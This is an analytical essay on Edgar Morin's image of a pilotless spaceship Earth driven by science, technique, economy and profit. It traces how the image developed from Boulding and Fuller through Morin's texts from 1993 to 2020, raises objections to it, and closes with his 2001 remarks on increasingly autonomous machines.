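# Edgar Morin's image of a pilotless spaceship Earth driven by science, technology, economy and profit

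## Spaceship Earth before Morin, and the ideas he brought to it

From the 1990s until the end of his life, the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin pictured the Earth as a spaceship with four engines and no pilot. In the standard version, the engines are science, technique, economy and profit. The French word "technique" means technology in the broad sense, including methods and forms of organisation as well as machines.

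Morin (1921–2026) worked at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, from 1951 and wrote more than sixty books. The largest is *The Method* (*La Méthode*), whose six volumes appeared between 1977 and 2004. It is the main statement of what he called complex thought, which means studying things together with the surroundings they depend on instead of dividing them among separate disciplines. In *Earth-Homeland* (*Terre-Patrie*, 1993), written with Anne Brigitte Kern, he applied complex thought to the whole planet.

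### The ship of the 1960s

The spaceship image predates Morin. The economist Kenneth Boulding gave it an economic meaning in "The Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth" (1966). He wrote that people had long behaved as if there were always more open land over the horizon, and he called this the "cowboy economy". He argued that it had to be replaced by a "spaceman economy", which has no unlimited reservoirs for drawing materials or dumping waste. The cowboy economy treats high throughput, the quantity of material that passes through production and consumption, as success, and gross national product is a rough measure of it. The spaceman economy aims to keep throughput low and judges success by the condition of the stock, in which Boulding included people's bodies and minds.

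In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), Buckminster Fuller, the American designer best known for the geodesic dome, used the image to ask how the planet should be operated. He wrote that everyone on Earth is already an astronaut, and that the outstanding fact about their ship is that "no instruction book came with it". Fuller thought this was useful because it had forced people to use their intelligence to work out how the ship keeps them alive. He compared coal and oil to a car's battery, which is good for starting the engine but foolish to drive on. The main engine, he argued, is the natural processes that renew life, and it has to run on the energy that sun, wind and water supply each day.

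Morin kept the image of a single vessel whose people share a fate, but he saw a different danger. Boulding's crew can ruin itself by using up the stores, which calls for better accounting, and Fuller's by misunderstanding the equipment, which calls for better design. Fuller treated the living world as the ship's engine, but Morin's engines are human activities that nobody directs, so his ship could be lost even with plenty of supplies.

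Fuller did touch on steering. He expected politicians to hand control to computers, whose impartiality would bring humanity to a safe landing. By contrast, a quarter of a century later, Morin and Kern (1993), in *Terra-Pátria*, the Brazilian edition of *Earth-Homeland*, counted the spread of machine logic into offices, schools and daily life among the planet's troubles. They wrote that a machine follows a programme, whereas a living being is capable of strategy, inventing its conduct as it meets the unexpected. On that view, even a complete instruction book would be of limited use.

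How much Morin took from Boulding and Fuller is uncertain. He used a line of Boulding's as an epigraph in *La Voie* (*The Way*, 2011), so he knew of Boulding by then, but this doesn't show where he found the metaphor in the 1990s. The phrase "spaceship Earth" had long been in common use. Morin and Kern also drew on the events and books that had made it popular. They recall the 1969 television pictures of the Earth from the Moon, and they date the alarm about the global environment to the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning about the oceans in 1969 and the Meadows report for the Club of Rome in 1972.

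### The ship and the motor in *Earth-Homeland*

Morin and Kern begin the "planetary era" in 1492, with the voyages and conquests that brought the parts of the globe into contact. By the late twentieth century those parts had come to depend on one another, which Morin and Kern illustrate with an imagined chain of events. German workers ask for a 5 per cent pay rise. The central bank fears inflation and raises interest rates, and the Bank of France does the same to keep capital from leaving for Germany. Japanese money also moves to Germany, and the United States, short of funds, raises its own rates. Consumption falls around the world. Poor countries pay more interest and export less, and the price of cocoa drops in Côte d'Ivoire, though nobody in the chain meant to harm cocoa farmers.

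Nobody governs it, either. Morin and Kern argue that a market economy needs a coherent set of institutions around it, and that no such set exists on the scale of the planet. They think sovereign states are too small for the problems that now cross their borders, and too attached to absolute sovereignty to combine. They compare these states to titans, "brutal and drunken, powerful and impotent" (translated here from the Portuguese). They were describing the missing pilot before Morin had given the image its familiar form.

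The ship appears in the third chapter, in a passage about the loss of faith in the future. From the 1970s the communist promise failed, Western economies entered a long slump, and development in much of the poorer world ended in stagnation, famine or civil war. Professional forecasters stopped predicting, and some closed their offices. Morin and Kern write, "The ship Earth sails in the night and the fog" (translated here). The ship's problem in this passage is poor visibility, and they don't mention what drives it.

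A dozen pages later, Morin and Kern call technoscience the "core and motor" of the planetary agony, rather than of a spaceship. By agony they mean a struggle that shows signs of both death and birth. Technoscience is science and technique so closely joined that each feeds the other and nothing outside them directs either one. In human reproduction, one of their examples, biology and medicine together had made it possible to conceive a child outside the womb and to diagnose a fetus before birth, and might soon allow parents to shape it to their wishes. They complain that, apart from abortion, none of this had entered democratic debate, and that citizens knew almost nothing about matters that specialists themselves knew only in fragments.

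In *La agonía planetaria*, a Spanish translation of the same chapter, Morin and Kern (1993) also write that a triad of science, technique and industry has taken charge of the human adventure, and that its course is out of control. So the chapter has a ship, a motor and a set of uncontrolled forces, but it doesn't place the motor in the ship, and it lists three forces rather than four. Industry is in the place that economy and profit would later take, and Morin kept changing the list for years.

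Morin and Kern nonetheless discuss economy and profit nearby. They describe how buying and selling had spread to blood, sperm, ova and fetal tissue, eroding every value except profit. They call international competition an "infernal machine" and quote the economist René Passet on how it works. In his account, firms pursue higher productivity whatever the consequences. They use the gains mainly to cut costs, instead of sharing them among consumers, workers and investors, and they cut costs to raise productivity again.

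That circle is an example of what engineers call positive feedback, which enlarges a deviation, whereas negative feedback cancels it, as a thermostat does when a room grows too warm. Morin and Kern treat the whole technical and economic course of the West since the late eighteenth century as one gigantic positive feedback, which feeds, amplifies and accelerates itself. This makes the later image more exact, because the spaceship's engines are speeding up as well as running without a pilot. Morin and Kern ask whether the acceleration has already passed a critical threshold, but they do not offer a way to measure one.

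### Why the engines are hard to control

Morin rules out shutting down the ship's engines because he sees them as ambivalent. He claims that the same development of science and technique produces both great goods and great dangers. Nuclear physics is the clearest example. Morin and Kern point out that mastery of the atom's energy brought both human progress and the means of human annihilation. They saw biology reach the same position in the 1980s, when knowledge of the genes led to the first genetic manipulations.

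One obvious objection is that governments do separate good uses from harmful ones. Many countries run reactors under inspection and build no bombs. This is evidence against the view that the good and the harm are wholly inseparable, but separating them takes treaties and inspectors as well as physics. A more serious weakness is that ambivalence by itself predicts very little. Morin and Kern write that the worldwide spread of technique, industry and cities has ambivalent effects, and that nobody yet knows which of them will prevail.

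Good intentions do not solve the problem either, according to Morin's principle of the ecology of action. Once an act enters its surroundings, it escapes its author's intentions because other acts and conditions affect it, and it may bring about the opposite of what the author meant. The James Bay dams in northern Quebec illustrate the principle, although Morin and Kern use them to criticize development and do not mention the term there. The public utility Hydro-Québec built the dams to supply cheap electricity and attract aluminium plants. The Cree who lived there received money for part of their land, and with it houses and household appliances. But the new lakes cut the migration routes of the caribou, and the fish became unsafe to eat. Men who could no longer hunt and fish took construction jobs and lost them when the work ended. Alcoholism spread, and the old community disintegrated.

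Morin and Kern blame phosphorus for the state of the fish, but the health warnings were due to mercury, which bacteria in the flooded soil convert into a form that builds up in fish. They also describe the Cree as disappearing, but the Cree population has grown, and in 1975 Cree leaders negotiated a treaty that gave their communities money and powers of self-government. This later history fits the principle rather well, since the builders of the dams had not planned it either.

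The last of Morin's terms is polycrisis, meaning several crises that act on one another and so do more harm together than they would separately. Morin and Kern apply it to the planet as a whole. In one of their examples, the loss of faith in the future makes nationalism more virulent, nationalism disrupts the economy, and economic disorder helps to split the world into rival states, with each trouble acting back on the others. Earlier in the chapter, without using the term, they describe similar interacting crises in the former Soviet bloc, a few years after communism ended there. The region had a political crisis because the new democracies were weak, an economic crisis because people had lost the old system's securities and not yet gained anything from the new one, and a national crisis because peoples who had just won sovereignty faced minorities who wanted the same. Morin and Kern observe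 that hardship fed nationalism and that the two together opened the way to new dictatorships. If a government had dealt only with the economy, the other crises would have undone its work.

Polycrisis fits awkwardly with the image of a ship and its engines, which suggests that controlling the engines would save the ship. Morin and Kern grant that technoscience is in one sense the major problem, since it set off both population growth and the threat to the environment, but they deny that controlling it now would be enough. Control would not end the environmental threat, the failures of development or the habit of thinking in fragments, and technoscience and civilisation depend on each other. They conclude that the most important problem is the way all the problems are connected, rather than any single one of them. On a strict reading, the engines are therefore a simplification of Morin's own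 theory, useful for naming the forces at work but poor at showing how they act on each other.

### Co-pilots

The book's conclusion returns to the idea of piloting but doesn't mention a spaceship or engines. In the English version, Morin writes, "We should not seek to pilot, but to co-pilot the Earth." He rejects the old ambition, which he attributes to Descartes, Buffon and Marx, to make humanity the master of nature. His objection is partly factual. People can kill bacteria by the billion but cannot stop resistant strains from spreading, and new viruses keep arriving. People have not learned to control their own nature either, and he sees the craving for mastery as a symptom of that. He proposes a partnership in which the Earth "commands through life, humankind through consciousness". People would use their technical power to tend and improve the planet.

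Morin's later complaint that the ship has no pilot is compatible with the view that humanity should not pilot the Earth if the two concern different things. The co-pilot passage is about the biosphere, which regulated itself long before there were people and which people cannot run alone. The four engines are human creations, and no natural process will regulate them for humanity. On this reading, people should claim less control over nature and take more control over what they have set in motion. Morin does not draw this distinction explicitly, but the advice in the third chapter agrees with it. There Morin and Kern call for curbing the flood of technology, arguing that the world must slow down before it can regulate anything.

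## How the list of engines changed, from the 1990s to 2005

In the preface to *La Voie*, Morin (2011) recalled that the idea had come to him during the 1990s. Four uncontrolled engines (science, technique, economy and profit) were carrying the spaceship Earth towards a very probable chain of catastrophes. He added that the catastrophes were not inevitable and that the ship could still change course. The fourth engine is "profit" in the French text but "afán de lucro" in the Spanish edition, *La Vía*. The Spanish phrase means the pursuit of profit, which is a motive rather than a sum of money.

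No dated text from the 1990s confirms his memory. *Earth-Homeland* does not yet connect the ship with its engines, and neither does the opening essay of Morin's 1997 book with the political scientist Sami Naïr. In the Italian edition, *Una politica di civiltà* (1999), Morin groups science, technique and economy as the forces that people had trusted since the nineteenth century to rid history of barbarism. Shortly before, he faults Marx for failing to see that governing means steering a ship through uncertainty, but that ship is a government, and the three forces do not drive it.

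### The versions in print

The earliest version of the list with a reasonably firm date is from 2002, but it is uncertain when the engines first appeared in print. In Morin's essay on globalisation, *Une mondialisation plurielle* (reprinted in 2009), four engines "associated and at the same time uncontrolled" (translated here) propel the ship: science, technique, industry and capitalism, with "profit" in brackets after capitalism. The essay mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it must have been written after them, and the sociologist Philippe Pierre (2018) cites it as a text of 2002. A Portuguese translation credited to *Le Monde*, Morin's *Por uma globalização plural* (2011), mentions the engines at the start and again near the end, but includes the word for profit only the second time.

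Two more versions came out in January 2003. On New Year's Day *Le Monde* published "Vers l'abîme ?" ("Towards the abyss?"). In its Portuguese translation, *Rumo ao abismo inevitável?*, Morin writes that advances in science, technique, industry and economy will carry the ship Earth forward, and that neither politics nor ethics regulates them. He doesn't count these forces or call them engines. The same month, a Spanish anthropology journal printed Morin's *¿Sociedad mundo, o Imperio mundo?* (2003), which repeats the 2002 sentence almost word for word. Morin later shortens the list in that article to a "cuatrimotor", a four-engined craft of science, technique, industry and profit. Some of the article was in French by the autumn of 2002, since Alain Caillé quotes lines that recur in it in *Présentation*, his introduction to an issue of the *Revue du MAUSS*. Caillé does not quote the engines,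 so it is unclear whether the French version included them.

The missing pilot appears in a lecture from about the same time, which a journal published in Spanish much later as Morin's *Más allá de la globalización y del desarrollo, desesperanzas y esperanzas* (2019). Morin must have spoken between September 2002 and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, because he mentions the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development and says nobody can tell whether there will be war with Iraq within a month. In this version, the ship's engines are science, technique, industry and economy, and its passengers are fighting among themselves.

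By late 2005 Morin had reduced the engines to three. In *Crise de la connaissance*, a lecture to the Semaines sociales de France (a yearly gathering of French social Catholics), Morin (2005) named science, technique and an economy "currently devoted to profit" (translated here), which no planetary body regulates.

| Date | Text | Engines | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *Une mondialisation plurielle* | Science, technique, industry, capitalism (profit) | Not mentioned; ethics should control the engines through politics |
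| 1 January 2003 | "Vers l'abîme ?", in Portuguese as *Rumo ao abismo inevitável?* | Science, technique, industry, economy, though not called engines | Not mentioned; neither politics nor ethics regulates these forces |
| January 2003 | *¿Sociedad mundo, o Imperio mundo?* | Science, technique, industry, capitalism (profit) | Not mentioned; same remedy as in 2002 |
| September 2002 to March 2003, printed 2019 | *Más allá de la globalización y del desarrollo* | Science, technique, industry, economy | None, and the passengers fight |
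| 2005 | *Crise de la connaissance* | Science, technique, economy devoted to profit | Nothing controls or guides the engines |
| 2011, recalling the 1990s | *La Voie*, preface | Science, technique, economy, profit | Not mentioned; a change of course is possible |

Morin used two different lists in the same winter, so these versions don't show a theory developing step by step. Still, industry has gone from the list by 2005, and "economy" and "profit" replace "capitalism". The list in the preface to *La Voie* matches none of the texts from 2002 and 2003, so Morin probably gave an old idea its newer wording when he looked back in 2011.

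The change from capitalism to economy was already under way in 2002. Directly after listing the engines, Morin writes that ethics, acting through politics, must control science, technique and industry. He then replaces the fourth engine, capitalism, with "economy", which he says must be regulated and become plural, with room for mutual societies, cooperatives and exchanges of services. His 1997 essay suggests a reason for preferring this broader term, which covers planned systems as well as markets. He argues there that Marxists had blamed capitalism for all of humanity's ills, although war and imperialism are far older, and the self-declared socialism of the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam and Cambodia had been worse.

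### What each engine does

The spaceship replaced an older image, the locomotive. In the 2002 essay, Morin criticises the idea of development for treating technical and economic growth as a locomotive that naturally pulls human development along. In 2005 he told his listeners that people no longer believed in a locomotive of history drawing humanity towards something better. He does not compare the two vehicles, but comparing them helps explain why the same forces went from guaranteeing progress to threatening it. More power gets a locomotive to its destination sooner because rails guide it, but makes an accident more likely in a spaceship with neither rails nor a pilot.

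Science does harm in two ways in these texts. Along with great benefits and knowledge that Morin called "fabulous" before the Iraq war, it produces weapons and genetic manipulation. It also produces ignorance, because it divides knowledge among closed disciplines whose specialists lose sight of global problems. This ignorance is directly relevant to the missing pilot, because people who cannot see the ship's course cannot correct it.

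Morin gives technique the least attention. In 2005 he says only that it is ambivalent, fit for the best and the worst. "Vers l'abîme ?" is more specific, and holds technical and industrial progress responsible for the decline of the biosphere, in a vicious circle of growth and environmental damage. The 2002 essay adds that industrial farming had already caused several food disasters. Because the shorter list omits industry, this kind of damage has to be attributed to technique or to the economy, and the list doesn't indicate which.

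The trouble with the economy is the one *Earth-Homeland* had described, a world market without world institutions to regulate it. In 2002 Morin judged the International Monetary Fund and similar bodies unfit for the task. The results, according to Morin, are new islands of wealth, spreading zones of poverty and one crisis after another. His most telling example is Argentina at the time of its financial collapse. Science and technique had made food plentiful there. The country produced five times what its people needed, he writes, while a quarter of the children in the province of Tucumán were severely malnourished.

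Morin also objects to governments' use of gross domestic product to judge the economy. GDP counts every activity that generates a flow of money as a gain, including those that followed the sinking of the oil tanker *Erika* and the great storm of 1999, and it leaves out good things that people do without pay.

Morin credits profit with some good, although it has the worst reputation of the four engines. Profit drives the film, music and television industries, which divide up work almost as factories do, but Morin points out that they have produced beautiful and powerful works as well as mediocre ones. He explains that each film or song, unlike a factory product, has to be new in some way, so the industries need creative people even though they often stifle them. Profit is therefore as ambivalent as science or technique, although the later lists don't indicate this.

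### Genetic manipulation as a worked example

In 2002 Morin calls the engines "associated" and writes that the interplay of science, technique, industry and capitalism is developing a world civilisation. He does not trace how one engine drives another, but genetic manipulation, one of the dangers he names, can show how. Morin writes that science gives people the power to manipulate genes, and that the economy that takes up this power is devoted to profit. The links between these two points come from the history of biotechnology.

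In 1973 the Californian biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA from different sources and had bacteria copy the result. This scientific discovery depended on a technique, using purified enzymes to cut DNA at known places. In 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded a company, Genentech, to sell what such bacteria could make, and human insulin was on the market by 1982. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court allowed an inventor to patent a living, genetically altered bacterium. When Genentech sold shares to the public that autumn, the price doubled on the first day.

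Cohen and Boyer's universities held patents on the basic method and earned more than 250 million dollars from licences. Some of that money paid for further research. In his 2005 lecture, Morin describes this kind of loop with what he calls the recursive principle, that a system's products are necessary for its own production. His examples are biological reproduction, in which people are both products and producers, and society, which makes individuals and consists of what they do. He does not apply the principle to the four engines, but it describes them better than a list of separate engines does.

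The same history counts against the word "uncontrolled". In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments, and the next year they agreed on safety limits at a conference at Asilomar in California. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these limits into rules in 1976. The rules applied only to laboratories it funded, and other countries wrote their own. The episode supports Morin's complaint that planetary regulation is missing, but not the stronger claim that nobody controls the engines.

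### Do the engines overlap?

Nuclear weapons, Morin's other standard example, fit the list less well. Physicists discovered fission, engineers learned to separate uranium and make plutonium, and industry built the plants, so three of the engines on the 2002 list were clearly involved. Profit is hard to find. DuPont, which built and ran the American plutonium works at Hanford during the war, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. The Soviet Union, which had abolished private industry, tested its own bomb in 1949.

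Fear and rivalry between states drove both programmes. Morin's lecture before the Iraq war treats this rivalry as a quarrel among passengers while the engines run, but in the nuclear case the rivalry was itself an engine. Morin could have made this correction, since his 1997 essay warns that the evils of money should not hide the evils that come from "the power of power" (translated here), but none of his lists of engines includes political power.

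In his January 2003 article, Morin considers two possible futures, a confederation of nations growing out of the United Nations and a "world empire" under the United States. The empire would give the ship a kind of pilot. But he expects the main problem to remain in either case, because ambition, greed and mutual incomprehension would persist. The image of a pilotless ship therefore makes the problem look simpler than Morin thought it was, since having a pilot would not be enough to solve it.

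Morin's own word "technoscience" supports the objection that science and technique are really one engine. So does the gene-splicing case, in which nobody could say where the discovery ended and the method began. But history gives some reason to separate them, because technique can run well ahead of science. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. The two also call for different controls, since inspectors can close a uranium plant but can't erase physicists' knowledge of fission. In 2002, however, Morin prescribes the same control for both, so on his own terms he could have listed them as a single engine.

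It is harder to say whether profit is a separate engine. Morin uses it in 2002 to explain what he means by capitalism, and in 2005 he describes it as the aim of the economy. Only the preface to *La Voie* lists it alongside the economy as an engine. If profit is simply the aim of the economy, that list counts one thing twice. The number four doesn't settle the question, because Morin kept it while changing which engines he listed, and he dropped it in 2005.

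Naming profit separately still has two advantages. First, profit also operates outside the economy in the narrow sense, as it did when patents began to shape biological research, and a list that names only the economy can easily leave this out. Second, the separate name leaves room for the plural economy that Morin wanted in 2002. A cooperative or a mutual society trades like any other business, but it exists to serve its members rather than to earn a return for investors. Someone who wants more of these is trying to weaken profit as an engine while keeping the economy running.

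The drying of the Aral Sea is the best evidence that economy and profit are separate engines. From the 1960s, Soviet planners who had production targets to meet but no shareholders to pay diverted the sea's rivers to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up.

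## From diagnosis to a change of course, 2009 to 2020

On 21 March 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, Morin issued the *Manifesto for the Metamorphosis of the World* with the political scientist and futurist Pierre Gonod and the artist Paskua. Morin, Gonod and Paskua (2009) write that the spaceship Earth has no driver and that its four engines (science, technology, economy and profit) are all uncontrolled. Without global governance, they add, the ship is heading for disaster, which they call "the most likely hypothesis". The manifesto already combines the missing pilot with the four engines that Morin named again two years later in *La Voie*.

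The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, were due to meet in London twelve days later. Governments were rescuing banks and car makers, and Morin and colleagues described politicians as suddenly eager to put "a pilot in the aircraft". Morin and colleagues were sceptical, and thought each government might simply protect its own economy. They remarked that most world leaders defend privileges, unlike the French nobles who gave theirs up on the night of 4 August 1789.

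### The argument behind the image

The passage about the ship takes only a few lines and skips some steps. With the steps that Morin supplies elsewhere, the argument is as follows:

1. Science, technique, economy and profit set the planet's course.
2. No institution on the scale of the planet controls them.
3. Without control they speed up instead of correcting themselves, and the harm they do grows.
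4. So if nothing changes, disaster is the most likely outcome.
5. Humanity could still gain control in time, although this is improbable.
6. So people should try to change course, without counting on success.

The third premise is essential because many things that nobody directs, such as languages and forests, do not end in disaster. Morin defended it in a lecture in Rabat on 27 April 2012, which the Moroccan academy of sciences printed ten years later as *Que peut-on espérer au 21e siècle ?* (Morin, 2022). He returns there to the positive feedback of *Earth-Homeland* and says that such a process leads to an explosion in the physical world, but in human societies can lead instead to a revolution or some other transformation. The premise therefore supports a forecast of upheaval rather than disaster. Morin expects disaster because he sees no sign yet of the transformation.

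In *La Voie*, Morin also explains why the engines don't slow down once they have met people's needs. He attributes an insatiable thirst to each: science for knowledge, technique for power, the economy for possessions and profit for riches. He writes that an unregulated economy gives profit free rein.

Morin also makes the argument without the spaceship. In the Rabat lecture, he says that the uncontrolled development of science, technology and the economy is dragging the planet into a "mad race" (translated here), and he counts the reign of profit among the worst things the West has spread. The ship is also absent from his April 2020 interview with Nicolas Truong for *Le Monde*, *Cette crise nous pousse à nous interroger sur notre mode de vie*, in which he blames the human disasters of the pandemic on defective thinking and an unbridled thirst for profit. France had given up making masks,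 cut its hospitals' resources and replaced stockpiles with just-in-time deliveries.

### Probable but not inevitable

In Rabat, Morin defined the probable as the future that an observer at a given time and place projects from good information about the past and present. Such a projection can be reasonable and still be wrong, because no observer sees everything already under way.

His main example is the battle for Moscow in 1941, when he was a young man in defeated France. That autumn a German victory in Europe looked very probable. But by Morin's account, Hitler had lost a month rescuing Mussolini's failed invasion of Greece. Heavy rain and an early frost then stopped the German army outside Moscow. Stalin learned that Japan would not attack Siberia, so he brought fresh troops west, and General Zhukov counter-attacked in early December. Within days Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and the United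 States entered the war. Historians disagree about whether the Greek campaign caused the delay, since spring floods might have held up the invasion of the Soviet Union anyway, but Morin's point does not depend on it.

The example proves that probable outcomes sometimes fail to happen, but not how often, because Morin chose it, like the Athenian victory over Persia, knowing how it ended. In the preface to *La Voie*, he recalls a case that ended badly. As a teenager in the 1930s he looked for a third way between Nazism and Stalinism, and the war ended that search. He writes in the same preface that a change of course is becoming less and less probable and may become impossible. He therefore treats hope as a wager, and he doesn't estimate the odds.

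### How metamorphosis is supposed to work

Morin calls the change he hopes for metamorphosis, a deep change of form that preserves identity. A caterpillar, for example, destroys and rebuilds itself inside the chrysalis, and the butterfly is both the same creature and a different one. In *La Voie*, Morin prefers this idea to revolution because it is just as radical but keeps what is worth keeping, including life, cultures and the inheritance of human thought. He argues that a system that can't solve its vital problems either breaks down or produces a richer system that can.

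He thinks humanity has undergone a metamorphosis before. In the Middle East, India, China, Mexico and Peru, small hunter-gatherer societies gave way to societies with cities, states and social classes. The change brought philosophy and literature as well as war and slavery, so a metamorphosis is not necessarily an improvement. The next one would create a society-world, a planetary society with law and institutions able to regulate the world economy. Nation states would continue to exist within it. Morin believes global communications and trade have already built its infrastructure.

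In Morin's account, the change would start at the margins. Modern science, he told his audience in Rabat, began with five or six people whose work circulated by letter. Scientific societies followed, then university departments, and by the twentieth century science was a powerful force in history. Morin sees similar beginnings in today's cooperatives, organic farms and fair-trade networks. They don't know about each other, and no party or government office keeps track of them. He wants people to list, compare and connect them until they join, like streams forming a river.

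One weakness of the caterpillar comparison is that a caterpillar inherits the instructions for becoming a butterfly, whereas a society inherits none. Morin partly concedes this when he says that nobody can define the metamorphosis in advance, just as nobody could know Mozart's *Requiem* before Mozart wrote it. The historical comparison is weak because the change was so slow. The first states arose thousands of years after the first farms, whereas the manifesto calls for a new course in time to prevent disaster. Two of Morin's examples of marginal movements that succeeded, science and capitalism, also grew into the forces that now drive the ship, so even if the local initiatives join up, someone will still have to steer what they become.

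### Institutions for steering

*La Voie* makes proposals on subjects from water to old age. To steer the planet, Morin starts with a reformed United Nations. He wants "not a world government, but a global governance" (translated here), in which a few institutions have real power to prevent war and enforce vital ecological and economic rules. Disarmament would begin with weapons of mass destruction. Other bodies would work to reduce inequality between countries and regulate migration. Together, these institutions might later become a confederation.

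The manifesto and *La Voie* both call for a permanent economic security council to regulate the world economy and control financial speculation. In *La Voie*, the council would also propose which activities should grow and which should shrink. Morin rejects the choice between growth and degrowth, and wants more public transport, renewable energy and services, but fewer private cars and throwaway goods. This is his clearest account of what changing course would mean for the engines, which would keep running while people used their power for different things.

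Morin complains that the G20 meetings produced no economic world order. That is a little harsh, since the London summit created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the world's financial system and agreed to triple the International Monetary Fund's resources to $750 billion. But the board can only make recommendations, which is far less than Morin wanted.

His plan for water shows how hard it would be to go further. He proposes a world authority to write rules for sharing water, with a tribunal to settle disputes and a system for checking compliance. He admits that an agency with such powers would need worldwide consent, and that nobody can yet envisage it. Local and national water policies could start at once.

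Institutions would not be enough unless people could understand what they were steering, and Morin and colleagues call education reform perhaps the condition for everything else. Schools should teach how the mind falls into error and illusion, what it is to be human, and how to understand other people. Morin uses economics as his example of the damage closed disciplines do, because most economists failed to foresee the crisis of 2008. When an economist in the Rabat audience objected that her profession was not a single bloc, Morin replied that he was criticizing the closed discipline, not economists as people.

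In *La Voie*, educational reform depends on a reform of thought, which in turn depends on education, and both depend on politics. Morin regards this as a virtuous circle, in which progress in one area helps the others. It could just as well be a deadlock, in which no reform can start until the others have. He answers that the local initiatives have already started. But new schooling takes a generation to affect how countries are run, and the manifesto describes education as a system with great inertia.

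### What kind of pilot?

In *Fundadores de esperanza*, a Spanish translation of an essay, Morin (2018) writes that to govern is to steer, which he calls an art of finding one's way in uncertain and possibly dramatic conditions. The journal dates the essay's first publication to 2009, but Morin probably wrote at least part of it earlier, because he refers in it to the twentieth century as "our century" and had made the same point about governing in 1997. Right after the remark on steering, he introduces the ecology of action, according to which the pilot's own commands will also have effects the pilot did not intend.

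Biofuels are an example. A pilot worried about oil and the climate might encourage farmers to grow crops for fuel. Morin and colleagues warn that this can conflict with feeding people. In *La Voie*, Morin connects the switch to biofuels with the rise in cereal prices that impoverished families before the crash of 2008.

Microcredit shows that success can also backfire. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh freed many poor people from moneylenders by lending to small groups whose members guaranteed one another's loans. Morin observes that its success attracted ordinary banks that did not share its principles, and that microcredit could now become another threat to poor people in debt.

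Morin concludes that politics always involves a wager, so it has to combine risk with precaution, and no formula can fix the balance beforehand. He also said in Rabat that people need aims and strategies rather than programmes, because a strategy can change with events without binding people to a fixed course as a programme does. On this view, the pilot resembles a group of institutions that set limits, watch the results and correct their mistakes more than a captain who knows the route. This fits his earlier advice to co-pilot the Earth.

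Such a pilot could still fail. In *La Voie*, Morin wants regions to be able to feed themselves and keep a minimum of economic independence, partly because this would help many people survive a planetary disaster.

### Objections and replies

Morin's image leaves out the people who own and manage the ship's engines. Company boards choose what to develop, ministries pay for research, and shareholders collect the profit. Morin could reply that nobody controls more than a part. When he isn't using the image, he readily names people. He told Truong that leaders obsessed with profitability had made culpable cuts to hospital spending. In *La Voie* he writes that state regulation and protection disappeared after the measures Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan took.

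That last example strengthens the objection, because if governments removed the controls, the controls once existed and some people wanted them gone. The remedy therefore has to do more than fill an empty pilot's seat, since people who profit from the present course will fight a new one.

Morin's broader method can bring these people back into the analysis. In *Libérer et écologiser les sciences sociales*, Foyer (2011) describes using it to study the dispute over genetically modified crops, although some of his fellow sociologists found Morin too obscure to be useful. He asked what a genetically modified maize plant was to each party. To a seed company it was a source of profit, to a lawyer a technology to regulate, and to an indigenous farmer an offence against a sacred being. This approach can show what each party wants, which a list of the four engines cannot.

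The forecast of disaster is also hard to test, because it has neither a date nor a numerical probability. It fits either outcome, since the absence of disaster would count as the improbable happening. When they discussed the pandemic, for example, Morin told Truong that he had expected uncontrolled globalisation to cause chains of catastrophes but had not foreseen a viral one. He said Bill Gates had made a better prediction in a 2015 talk, which Morin misdated to 2012. Gates had named the danger, a highly contagious virus, and the preparations it required, so anyone could check whether he was right.

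Morin argues in his defence that the unexpected can't be forecast in detail. In the same interview he said that all the twentieth-century forecasts that projected present trends into the future had collapsed. That is a fair point, but it also applies to his own forecast, since he defines the probable as just such a projection. His forecast is more useful as separate warnings that people can check, such as those about nuclear weapons and damage to the biosphere. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although more countries now have them. Carbon dioxide in the air has kept rising. The word "uncontrolled" misses this difference, since governments have partly controlled the first danger and largely failed to control the second.

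A ship has one helm, so the image also suggests a world government, which many people would fear more than having no pilot. Morin explicitly rejects a world government. But a body with the power to prevent war would sometimes have to overrule a nuclear state, and he doesn't explain how it could do so without becoming a world government.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is better evidence for his position than anything he cites. Under this treaty, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members to comply. It shows that states can steer together without a world government, and that some global governance already existed in 2009. However, the problem was unusually manageable because few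 companies made the chemicals and substitutes were soon available, whereas fossil fuels are much harder to replace.

Morin recognizes that the passengers of spaceship Earth travel in unequal conditions. In *La Voie* he quotes, without naming its author, a line by the Uruguayan writer Eduardo Galeano that compares development to a voyage with more castaways than passengers. He told Truong that the lockdown had exposed the gap between families in cramped flats and people who could leave for a second home, and that he himself had a garden.

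The inequality affects what a change of course would require of each passenger. Morin cites a calculation that if China had three cars for every four people, as the United States did, it would have 1.1 billion cars, when the whole world had 800 million. The roads and car parks would cover almost as much land as China uses to grow rice. This is an effective argument against endless growth, but it implies that the Chinese should forgo what Americans already have. Morin replies that rich countries should cut back on what they need least, while others grow according to their most urgent needs and receive free equipment for producing renewable energy. In the manifesto, Morin and colleagues ask how living standards can rise in poorer countries without changing those in richer ones. They suggest that Europe begin by harmonising its own wages, taxes and social protection, but they leave the worldwide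 question open.

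## Artificial intelligence and transhumanism in Morin's warnings, 2001 to 2026

Morin discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in *L'Identité humaine* (*Human Identity*, 2001), the fifth volume of *The Method*, well before the manifesto and *La Voie*. In the passage, which the French teaching site Cahier de Prépa reproduces, he describes machines as growing more autonomous over time. Unlike living things, which were autonomous from the start, machines began as tools that depended entirely on their users. Information theory, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) and the computer then arrived almost together, and machines became increasingly able to pilot themselves. Morin adds that they still did so through software and programmes that humans had drawn up. The passage does not mention the spaceship or its engines, although he was listing the engines in print about a year later.

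### What Morin claimed in 2001 and what he imagined

Morin writes that researchers in 2001 were studying software that could grow more complex with experience, and "neural" computers that might approach the complexity of brains and surpass their calculating power. He held that such machines would remain radically different from human minds as long as they could not feel, and that they could not yet reproduce or regenerate themselves, or free themselves from humans.

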